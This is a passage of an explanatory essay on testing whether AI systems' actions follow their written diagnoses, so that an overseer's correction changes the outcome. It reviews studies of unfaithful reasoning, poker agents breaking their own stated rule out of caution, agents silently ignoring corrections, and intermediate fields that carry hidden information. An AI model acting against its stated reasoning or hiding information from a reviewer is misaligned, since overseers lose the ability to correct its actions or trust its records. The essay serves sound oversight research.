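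Models also followed corruptions more often than corrections, except in fact-checking, where the two rates were closer. This is the opposite of what an overseer needs, because an overseer edits a diagnosis to fix it. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers corrected only structures the model had got wrong and corrupted only those it had got right. The corrections may therefore have involved harder cases.

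Most of the gap disappeared when a software tool applied the fixed function, so some of it also comes from trouble with the final calculation. Nothing in the default prompt indicated that anyone might edit the structure, so a model could have treated a conflict with the input as a mistake in the prompt.

All twelve models had open weights, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode in the Qwen 3 models. The results therefore don't show how a current frontier model, or one that reasons at length before answering, would perform. Real diagnoses also rarely imply exactly one remedy.

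The test builds on work from 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in questions and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut short, reworded or added mistakes to a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that in a later planted-cue test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. It also cites a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even if a model doesn't mention a cue, the reasoning it did write may still affect the answer, and editing that reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, tests this effect directly.

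### Stated decisions and actual moves in poker

An agent can announce a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or act differently from the decision it announced. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both failures in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, where code can compute a reference action for every decision. The players were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

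The agents almost always did what they had announced. When Wang read the decision from an explicit tag, Haiku's action contradicted it 0.7 percent of the time and Gemini's 1.8 percent. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 1.4 percent, although only 62 percent of its responses contained a tag. A program that searched the agents' prose for phrases such as "should raise" produced much higher rates, 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22 percent for Gemini. It had often mistaken an option that the agent mentioned and then rejected for the decision. A builder who infers the diagnosis or the remedy from free text may therefore be measuring the errors of the program that reads it.

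A match between tag and action says little about whether a diagnosis governs a remedy, because the tag already states the remedy. The step from reasoning to decision is the closer parallel, and it failed more often. To examine it, Wang asked Haiku to fill in four labelled lines before each move:

- Equity is the estimated chance that the hand will win.
- Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot plus that cost. Paying 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167.
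- The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet and stay in).
- The decision is to fold, check, call or raise.

In one hand, Haiku stated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule requires a raise whenever equity exceeds pot odds by more than 0.05, which put the threshold at 0.217, and Haiku's stated equity was almost twice that. Haiku called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". A check that compared only the announced decision with the move would have passed this hand.

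Haiku's choice differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and all four lines were readable in 653 of those. In 37.8 percent of the 653, the equity estimate was badly off. In 33.4 percent, the inputs were plausible but the decision broke the rule on the line above it. The remaining 28.8 percent were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 8.4 percent of its readable errors, so this weakness varies a good deal between models.

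Of Haiku's 218 violations, 99.5 percent were more cautious than the rule. Mistakes in comparing two numbers would have gone in both directions, so something else in the model's processing, probably a general pull towards caution, must have overridden the numbers. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, violations fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions.

The rule came from the prompt, so Haiku was repeating an instruction rather than stating its own principle. The rule is also a simplification, and calling with 0.42 may be good poker. But the written decision contradicts the written rule whether or not the rule is wise, and that contradiction is useful to an overseer. A doctor would make the same error by recording a 12 percent chance of bacterial meningitis and a 2 percent treatment threshold, then withholding antibiotics because the signs were "marginal", and anyone who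 compared the two numbers could find it.

### Knowing the state of things and acting on it

Other researchers have compared what a model reports or represents about a situation with what it does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text, with walls, a key and a locked door, and separately asked it about its surroundings. In three collisions they describe, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but moved into the wall anyway.

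The researchers also found that most changes in the model's favoured move during its reasoning came without a change in the accuracy of six reports about the current state. The favoured move changed at 682 points, and at least one report switched between right and wrong at only 14 of them, or 2.1 percent.

Written reasoning, by contrast, had a strong effect. The researchers added a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time its probability for the eventual action was below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6 percent of cases. This is encouraging for a design that puts the diagnosis in the text before the remedy. However, the added sentence named a move, which is a remedy. A sentence correcting a fact about the grid might have had less effect.

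In the median case, the favoured move stopped changing by about halfway through the reasoning. An agent that reasons at length and writes its diagnosis last may therefore have chosen the remedy before writing the diagnosis.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared models' beliefs with their actions in repeated two-player games. Each model had to work out how often its opponent chose each of two options and respond accordingly. The researchers estimated the model's belief from its internal activity and calculated the best reply to it. For three open models, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. One reason was that the models preferred whichever option was labelled "A". They would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated. The prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, which left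 no room to calculate. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

Newer models show a similar mismatch in the more practical choice of whether to use an outside tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task needed and separately let them attempt it. They scored the tools each model named and the tools it used out of 100, by how closely each set matched the tools required. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 scored 94.2 for its judgement and 58.5 for its behaviour, and GPT-5.5 scored 68.1 and 32.7. Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 8.0 for judgement and 45.5 for behaviour, because it often named tools that it then did not use.

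In all three studies, the researchers obtained the belief or judgement separately from the action. Their results show that models don't reliably act on correct information they hold. The results don't show what would happen if that information were in a required field directly before the choice, so a builder still has to run an intervention test.

### Right answers that do not depend on the stated reasons

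A diagnosis should also depend on the case file. A researcher can test this by editing the evidence and checking whether the diagnosis changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3 percent of the concepts.

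One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a defect in the great vessels of the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect in explaining its answer. Removing the facial features from the question left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. The researchers conclude that the heart defect was a real cause of the answer and that citing the facial features was a rationalisation.

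That conclusion is too strong. If five signs all point to one disease, a good doctor will reach the same diagnosis from any four of them, but that doesn't mean none of the five mattered. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can remain after a deletion. The same problem affects their most striking result, that the share of concepts whose deletion changed the answer was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Correct answers may have had more evidence behind them. Models also tended to be less consistent on the questions where deletions had more effect, so some of those answers might have changed on a second try with nothing deleted.

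*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and whether the answer was right, which is further evidence against a general rule that correct answers have worse reasons. Still, a right answer seems to be poor proof of sound reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning one step at a time, 49.5 percent of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

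Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, dealt with redundancy by removing findings in combination. They split each of 500 structured cases into eight findings and scored the candidate diagnoses with every possible subset visible, 256 in all. For each subset they measured a diagnosis's lead over its nearest rival, v. The joint effect of findings a and b is then

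v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither).

A large value means that the pair does something the two findings don't do separately. The same method extends to groups of three.

Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 strong examples of these joint effects, a sample that deliberately included suspicious cases, and judged 111 medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. The invalid ones all involved findings that were absent or negative. In one, the absence of recent travel increased a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A deletion test of one finding at a time would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs would have caught 4. The sample came from the three-way analysis, so it can't show how many invalid effects that analysis missed.

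The audit also shows why a tester should record scores as well as the top diagnosis. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens muscles, the file mentioned a relative with the same disease. Removing that line changed BioMistral's top diagnosis. In one Qwen model, the correct diagnosis stayed in first place, but its lead shrank sharply. A tester who checked only whether the top diagnosis changed would have missed how heavily the Qwen model relied on that line.

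### When a model is right to disregard the edit

Suppose an overseer changes the prod-api diagnosis to "a surge of visitors", but the traffic records in the case file are flat. A good engineer would not add capacity on that evidence. A model that ignores the edit and deals with the oversized import does better than one that follows the edit, but the intervention test counts ignoring the edit as a failure.

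Reasoning models often resist bad edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted false facts, faulty steps and irrelevant text in the reasoning of nine open models, using problems the models had already solved. The models usually still reached the right answer. They often expressed doubt just after the planted text, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Larger models generally recovered more reliably.

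How often a model follows a planted error also depends on how hard the task is for that model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in the reasoning of three small models and had them continue from there. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which the researchers count as following the error.

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
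|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

A check by human readers suggests that the figure for Gemma on hard reasoning is too high, but the order of the three tasks held. In a cleaner comparison, changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9 percent of continuations on school maths and 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic. A model can disregard the altered step only if it can reach the answer another way. Somov and colleagues found the same pattern in code and chemistry. A model is therefore most likely to follow a bad diagnosis in difficult cases, where the overseer is least able to spot it.

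The objection therefore holds for edits that contradict the case file, where a low score may mean the model was right to ignore the new diagnosis. It does not hold for corrections, because they agree with the case file. Models followed corrections less often than they followed edits that contradicted the file.

If the record blames visitors and the agent fixes the import without objecting, the overseer has a false account of what happened and why. The agent should instead stop and object, citing the flat traffic records, but models in the test by Somov and colleagues couldn't do that because they could write only the answer. Objections are also hard to detect reliably in free text. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the AI judge that classified the continuations, the share of non-failing cases it labeled silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent. A separate field for objections would make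 it clear in most of these cases whether the model had objected.

### Running the test on another system

A builder can adapt the test to a system whose diagnoses allow more than one remedy. This requires past cases, a copy of the system that cannot take real actions, and a few days of specialists' time.

1. Write down which remedies each diagnosis permits before looking at any output. Where a threshold applies, code can do this. Elsewhere, ask two specialists to list the acceptable remedies separately, and drop the cases on which they disagree.
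2. Run the system on the cases, with the diagnosis and the remedy in fixed fields. Run each case several times without edits to learn how often the remedy changes by chance.
3. Calculate self-consistency, the share of cases in which the remedy is one that the system's own diagnosis permits.
4. Edit the diagnoses in the ways listed in the table below. Where the edit should change the remedy, choose a new diagnosis that rules out the old remedy, or a model that disregards the edit will appear to follow it.
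5. Run each case again with the same case file and the edited diagnosis. Let the system choose a remedy or object, and require it to quote evidence if it objects. Remove its earlier reasoning, which may still argue for the old remedy, unless the live system would keep that reasoning after an overseer's edit.
6. For each type of edit, count how often the system followed it, objected, or disregarded it without comment.

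| Edit | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong diagnosis | "Surge of visitors" becomes "import too big for the server" | The remedy changes |
| Switch to another cause that the evidence leaves open | The import and a memory leak exchange probabilities | The remedy changes |
| Move a probability across the threshold | Bacterial meningitis goes from 12% to 1%, with a threshold of 2% | The remedy changes |
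| Move it as far without crossing | Bacterial meningitis goes from 12% to 23% | The remedy stays the same |
| Contradict the case file | "Surge of visitors", with flat traffic | The system objects and cites the traffic |
| Reword without changing the meaning | "Import too big" becomes "import exceeds memory" | The remedy stays the same |

The two edits to the meningitis probability are the same size, so comparing them shows whether the system responds to the threshold or to any change in the number. They work best when the evidence is thin enough to support either figure. The rewording edit is a necessary control because wording alone can affect a model. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than when they planted errors.

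The most important figure is the share of corrections that the system follows. If it follows 70 out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 78 percent, so a hundred corrections are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to distinguish a rate of 70 percent from one of 75. If the system objected to 10 of the other 30, the overseer at least knows about those. In the remaining 20, the system went ahead without objecting and used a remedy that the corrected diagnosis rules out.

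A separate check should test how the diagnosis depends on the case file. It should remove findings, including negative ones, both singly and in related groups, and record how far each probability moves even if the leading diagnosis stays the same.

The builder should repeat the whole test whenever the model changes, even if the new model is more accurate. In the code task, Qwen-3 32B was slightly more self-consistent than Llama-3.1 70B (0.66 against 0.60). After the edits, Qwen scored 0.24 and Llama scored 0.43.

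## Making the remedy depend on the diagnosis

When a system fails the intervention test, an overseer can still read its diagnosis, but correcting the diagnosis may not change the remedy. To make the remedy depend on the diagnosis, the builder can tell the model to follow the diagnosis, train it to do so, hide the case file from the step that chooses the remedy, or let ordinary code choose the remedy. Each method enforces the dependence more strictly than the one before, but also makes it harder for the system to recover from a wrong diagnosis.

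### Instructions

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. Somov and colleagues tried two additions to their standard prompt. One warned the model of possible edits and told it to prefer the structure over the original input wherever the two conflicted. The stronger one called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

The stronger version raised the twelve models' average strong score (consistency both before and after an edit) from 0.46 to 0.48 on chemistry grading and from 0.46 to 0.51 on fact-checking. Individual models' scores changed much more, with some rising and others falling.

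| Model | Task | Standard prompt | Warning | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Grading | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | Fact-checking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Grading | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Fact-checking | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Grading | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fact-checking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The paper concludes that stronger prompting brings only limited improvement. That matches the averages but understates the large gain for Qwen-3 32B on fact-checking. Still, a builder could not predict from the table which model will benefit on which task. The stronger prompt also lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on fact-checking from 0.72 to 0.58, probably because a model told to rely on its checklist also relies on the entries it got wrong.

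The stronger version also instructs the model to follow a diagnosis without objecting, even when the case file contradicts it, which is what an overseer should least want. A better instruction would be to base the remedy on the diagnosis alone, and to stop and object if the case file contradicts it. Somov and colleagues did not try this. An instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including, but the builder has to rerun the intervention test to find out whether it helped.

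### Training

Training can directly reward a model for following an edited diagnosis. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B with *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred answer followed the edited structure, and the other was "stubborn", keeping to what the original input implied.

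Qwen's strong score rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and fell from 0.31 to 0.29 on fact-checking. The last column of the table divides the strong score by self-consistency.

| Task (Qwen-3 8B) | Self-consistency | Strong score | Consistent cases that survived the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| Fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
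| Statements against tables | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| Code | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

After training, Qwen's grades matched its own rubrics much more often, but among the cases that matched, the share that followed an edit hardly changed. On fact-checking, training made the model more accurate (0.63 to 0.92) and more self-consistent, but its answers became less responsive to edits. An engineer who measured only accuracy and self-consistency would have called this training a success. Llama improved most on code, from 0.22 to 0.34, though its results there varied considerably between training runs.

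*Lift*, a related method, needs no fixed function from reasoning to answer. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with a false or conflicting statement and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes:

faithfulness of step i = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning with step i replaced).

The method then fine-tunes the model to raise this score. The score is more sensitive than a count of changed answers because it also detects a loss of confidence when the answer stays the same. But it also rewards a model for being swayed by false statements, so a builder who trains on it should separately check that the model still objects to a diagnosis the evidence rules out.

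Some ordinary training may strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its answer as a side effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed, isolated and shuffled the sentences in the reasoning of 16 commercial and open models. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 depended on their written steps, and attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. But when judging the sentiment of a text, Grok-4 depended on its steps less in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode. The models are also finished products from different companies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one training method. Removing a sentence changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54 percent of the time on school maths, although the paper elsewhere groups it with the models whose reasoning has little effect on their answers.

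Instructions and training both leave the case file in front of the model when it chooses the remedy.

### Factored cognition and separate calls

The alternative is to divide the work between calls to the model and control what each call can see. The general form of this idea is called *factored cognition*. Ought, a research non-profit, introduces it on its project page *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question in a field of physics you have never studied. You would probably fail. If you could delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also had 15 minutes to work, you could do much more, and more still if each copy had 100 assistants of its own. Ought asked which problems people could solve by combining small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture.

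Ought was interested in training AI systems on deliberation, which requires recording it as many small tasks. Dividing the work this way also makes it easier to check. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems they supervise only by their final results. Passing a diagnosis from one call to another creates a step that people can supervise.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the division also makes a model rely on its stated reasoning. One of their questions asked whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned to "no" in a single passage. With *factored decomposition*, the model used one call to break the question into smaller ones: what kind of animal is Scooby-Doo,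 how big is a Great Dane, and how big is a kangaroo's pouch? It answered these in separate calls that didn't include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call. In an intermediate version, the model wrote and answered the same smaller questions in a single call.

The researchers tested one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They planted a mistake in its reasoning, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The figures are percentages, or percentage points in the last row.

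| | Chain of thought | Small questions, one call | Small questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the increased sensitivity to planted mistakes came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers, which doesn't require separate calls. Only separate calls protected against the user's suggestion, because a call asking about the size of a Great Dane, for example, doesn't include the answer the user favours. This suggests that a diagnosing system should write the diagnosis in a call that doesn't include any remedy proposed by the user or an earlier step.

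Using separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points and did not remove the influence of the suggestion. The call that chose the small questions included the original question, with the suggestion in it, and so did the final call, alongside the collected answers. The model could therefore generate small questions that favoured the suggested answer, or produce a final answer without using the collected ones.

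More recently, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that breaking a question into parts does not supply facts a model lacks, although it helps the model admit that it does not know. A separate diagnosis call will therefore not make a model recognise a failing disk if it never considers disks. The paper's main experiments also used divisions that people had checked, and it warns that weaker models are less reliable at writing their own.

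### What the second stage can see

In the 2023 study, factored decomposition isolated the small questions but not the final answer. The final step matters most for a remedy. If that step receives the case file as well as the diagnosis, splitting the work into two calls only hides the earlier reasoning. The model can still choose a restart because of the recommendation in the January note, regardless of the diagnosis.

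If the second stage receives only the diagnosis, the file can affect the remedy only through what the first stage wrote. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, defines this ideal formally. Let z be the input, x the written reasoning and y the answer. Generation normally has the form

p(x | z) × p(y | z, x),

in which the answer depends on both the input and the reasoning. The faithful form is

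p(x | z) × p(y | x),

in which the input affects the answer only through the reasoning.

To get the second form, a builder must do more than prevent the model from looking back at the input when it answers. *CASE* points out that the model's internal states for the reasoning text formed while it had access to the input, so they can carry information that the words do not. A fresh call that receives only the text of the diagnosis prevents this, since the model must compute new internal states from that text.

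The wording of a diagnosis can still suggest a remedy. Suppose the first stage writes "memory pressure of the kind a restart cleared in January". A second stage that receives only this diagnosis will probably recommend a restart. If an overseer then corrects "memory pressure" to "an oversized import" but leaves the rest unchanged, the second stage may still recommend a restart. Less obvious cues, such as calling the fault "brief" or "minor", can partly determine how strong the response will be, even if the named cause is right.

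*Concept bottleneck models*, an earlier design for image classifiers that Koh and colleagues named in 2020, ran into the same problem. One of their models took an X-ray of a knee and estimated features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs. A second model then graded the arthritis from those features alone. A doctor who disagreed about the bone spurs could correct the estimate and get a new grade.

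In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the features could carry information their names didn't describe. The second model usually received a number for each feature instead of a yes or no, and that number could encode other information about the image. Training both models together makes this more likely, because training then rewards the first model for passing on anything that helps the second, even if it doesn't match the feature's name.

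The probabilities in a typed diagnosis are numbers of this kind. Without joint training, a language model has less incentive to hide information in the decimals of "12.4 percent", but training both stages on the remedy's success would create that incentive. Rounding the probabilities, or passing on only whether each one crosses its threshold, leaves less room for hidden information. To test text, the builder can replace the first stage's wording with a standard description of the same cause and run the second stage again. If the remedy changes, it depended on something in the wording other than the cause.

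| What chooses the remedy | How the case file can bypass the diagnosis | What the remedy may fail to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| A model with the case file and the diagnosis | Directly | Nothing that is in the file |
| A model with a diagnosis in free text | Through facts and hints in the wording | Facts the first stage left out |
| A model with typed fields | Through the numbers and the choice of entries | Facts that have no field |
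| A fixed rule that reads typed fields | Through the same numbers and entries, if the rule uses them | Facts that the rule does not mention |

The right-hand column can matter a great deal. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert who had read a film review made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges each rated one step of the argument without seeing the others, and the method accepted the claim only if every step looked valid.

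Of the 49 claims analysed, 25 were false. The method accepted nine of these under one plausible setting of the scoring rule. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The review made clear elsewhere that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this.

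A stricter setting accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. A second stage that receives a short diagnosis is in much the same position as Ought's judges. It can check whether the remedy fits the diagnosis, but not whether the diagnosis left out an important fact.

### Letting code compute the remedy

The strictest method is to have a software tool, rather than the model, compute the answer. In another experiment by Somov and colleagues, the model still wrote the rubric, checklist, query or code trace, but then had to pass it to such a tool. After an edit, the researchers checked whether the model passed on the edited version.

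Making the remedy depend on the diagnosis left most faithfulness gaps below 0.03 across eight models and four tasks. The exceptions were small models that had trouble writing a valid tool call, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 0.26 on grading. The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the original gaps, such as 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in another for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking. The exact reduction is therefore uncertain, but it is clear enough that most of the final gaps were small.

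The test behind these figures checked whether a model copied a structure into a tool call intact, which is much easier than working out the structure's consequences. The figures therefore do not mean that the models had learned to reason from their diagnoses. The tool's design made the remedy depend on the diagnosis, because the tool had nothing else to work from. A builder can go further and have the code read the diagnosis field directly, so that the model cannot copy it wrongly.

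The tool did not make the answers more accurate. The table gives the models' average accuracy, and the first column is their accuracy with no intermediate structure.

| Task | No structure | Structure, model answers | Structure, tool answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Statements against tables | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Code | not given | 0.40 | 0.30 |

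The researchers' tool made the answers more controllable but worse on three of the four tasks. A model that wrote a faulty query and then answered for itself could still get the right answer by looking at the table, whereas the tool ran the faulty query. On fact-checking, the models were right far more often with no checklist than when a tool turned their checklists into verdicts, so either the checklists were often wrong or the rule for combining them was too crude.

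### A clinical agent that writes no text

Three systems published in 2026 use fixed rules in more realistic settings. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent for emergency departments that makes decisions without generating text. A decision model uses the patient's record to assign a probability to each option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses, or to a "yes" answer to a question, such as whether to order a test. A controller written in ordinary code then takes the most probable action, or orders any test whose probability reaches 0.5. The system logs every question, probability and rule.

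The researchers ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5 percent correctly, while an agent built on language models got between 86.1 and 91.7 percent, depending on the model. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, compared with more than 90 for the language-model agent. At that speed, a reviewer can remove a test result and repeat the diagnosis almost immediately. In patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, which is good evidence that the diagnosis depended on the right part of the case file.

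It also helped explain mistakes. The system was at least 70 percent confident in 269 diagnoses, four of which were wrong. In all four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system diagnosed that instead. When the researchers removed the report that caused the jump, the diagnosis became correct in three of the four cases.

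The system goes from diagnosis to treatment by asking the same kind of questions. It first asks whether each of 42 categories of medication and 100 groups of procedures is indicated, and then chooses drugs and doses. It then checks for allergies and poor kidney function, and a reviewer can see each step. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the system first proposed metronidazole with ceftriaxone. The allergy check rejected ceftriaxone and then its replacement, cefazolin, before accepting ciprofloxacin.

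The model that answers the treatment questions receives the patient's chart as well as the diagnosis. The fixed rules make each order depend on a stated probability, but they don't ensure that the probability depends on the diagnosis. When the researchers removed one kind of information at a time while keeping the diagnosis, 264 of 285 treatment probabilities changed by at most 0.05. This would happen if the probabilities depended mostly on the diagnosis, but also if the rest of the chart made up for whatever was removed. Replacing the diagnosis with a different one would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not describe such a test.

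Decision2Care's treatment results are strong, but they cover only patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly. It ordered 97.0 percent of the treatments that the scoring guidelines called for, against 81.5 to 95.1 percent for the language-model agents. An AI judge rated 88.2 percent of its drug decisions as consistent with guidelines, compared with 81.4 percent for the care that the hospital had recorded on the first day. These results cannot show what happens to the treatment when the diagnosis is wrong or when a doctor corrects it.

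### A billing check that abstains without a quotation

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking medical bills in which the diagnosis fully determines the final ruling. Code checks whether each billed item exists in the fee catalogue valid at the time, whether the quantity is allowed and whether two items exclude each other. A language model then answers one question per item: does the doctor's documentation support it, contradict it, or lack a required detail? If the model answers "support" or "contradict", it must quote the documentation, and code checks that the quoted words occur there. Without a valid quotation, the system records the item as incomplete.

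The system turns these findings into a ruling using a fixed order of priority. Any contradiction or broken rule means the bill is not supported. If there are none, any incomplete item or missing catalogue rule makes the case impossible to evaluate, and a missing detail makes the documentation insufficient. The system approves a bill only if every item passes.

In one test case, a bill listed a code "I1", apparently a slip for "I01", the code for drawing blood. When the model Qwen3 14B handled the whole case in one call, it correctly found that no rule existed for I1 but approved the bill anyway. The two-part system prevented this because the same finding led automatically to "not evaluable".

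The researchers tested four open models on 36 invented cases. The table compares the two-part system with a single call that received the whole catalogue and the same instructions about priority.

| Model | Correct rulings, two-part | Correct rulings, single call | Wrongly approved, two-part | Wrongly approved, single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
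| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

In total, the two-part system made 111 correct rulings out of 144, compared with 118 for the single call, but it wrongly approved only 6 bills, compared with 16. That could be a good trade for someone who cares mainly about improper payments, although nearly all of the reduction in wrong approvals came from MedGemma.

The quotation check explains some of the lost accuracy. It blocked 21 judgements in the two-part system and a variant of it, and 19 of them were right. In one of those 19 cases, the documentation included an express statement that an examination had not taken place. Gemma correctly answered that this contradicted the bill but supplied no quotation, so the system abstained. The system could have asked the model again for the quotation, and a builder who copies the design should add that step. The check also accepts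 useless quotations, even a single letter that occurs in the documentation.

The catalogue's lists of required details were a simpler part of the design and worked better. They set out what the documentation must contain for each item, such as the type of wound and how the doctor treated it. When the researchers removed these lists, every model became worse at detecting missing details. Gemma identified 13 of 14 items with missing details when it had the lists and 7 when it did not.

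### Separating a proposal from permission to act

The third system also separates what a model proposes from what it has enough evidence to do. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for combining data from two brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia. The files have short, poorly documented column names. For example, a column named "Dx" holds diagnosis codes, but nothing records whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. A model could correctly label the column "diagnosis" and still have no basis for merging it with another.

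Code first extracts facts from the files, such as value ranges and dictionary entries, and a language model arranges them on an "evidence card". The model then uses the card to propose a label, which corresponds to the diagnosis, and an action, which corresponds to the remedy. It can accept the mapping, repair it, abstain, or refer it to a person. A controller then checks the required evidence and decides whether the mapping may go ahead.

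Each case also came with a previously proposed mapping for the model to check. The researchers ran 230 cases twice, first with the proposal hidden and then with it visible. Showing the proposal raised agreement with the reference from 85.7 to 87.0 percent for Gemma 4's labels and from 40.9 to 83.0 percent for its actions. An audit that scored only the labels would have missed almost all of the change.

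Showing the proposal had opposite effects on the two models. The share of cases in which the model tried to commit to a mapping without enough evidence fell from 37.8 to 19.1 percent for Gemma 4 but rose from 20.0 to 35.2 percent for Qwen3. These figures count attempts before the controller's check, and they show why the workflow needs that check. The reference answers came from the researchers' own rules, so agreement with them shows consistency more than correctness.

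The researchers tested the controller by changing one decisive piece of evidence in each of 58 artificial cases. In 55 of them, the controller gave the right answer both before and after the change. A dummy program that always repeated its first answer scored perfectly on the original cases and zero on the pairs, which shows why a test needs both versions. The researchers did not run the language models on the changed cases, so the test supports the controller's rules but does not show whether the models' own proposals follow the evidence.

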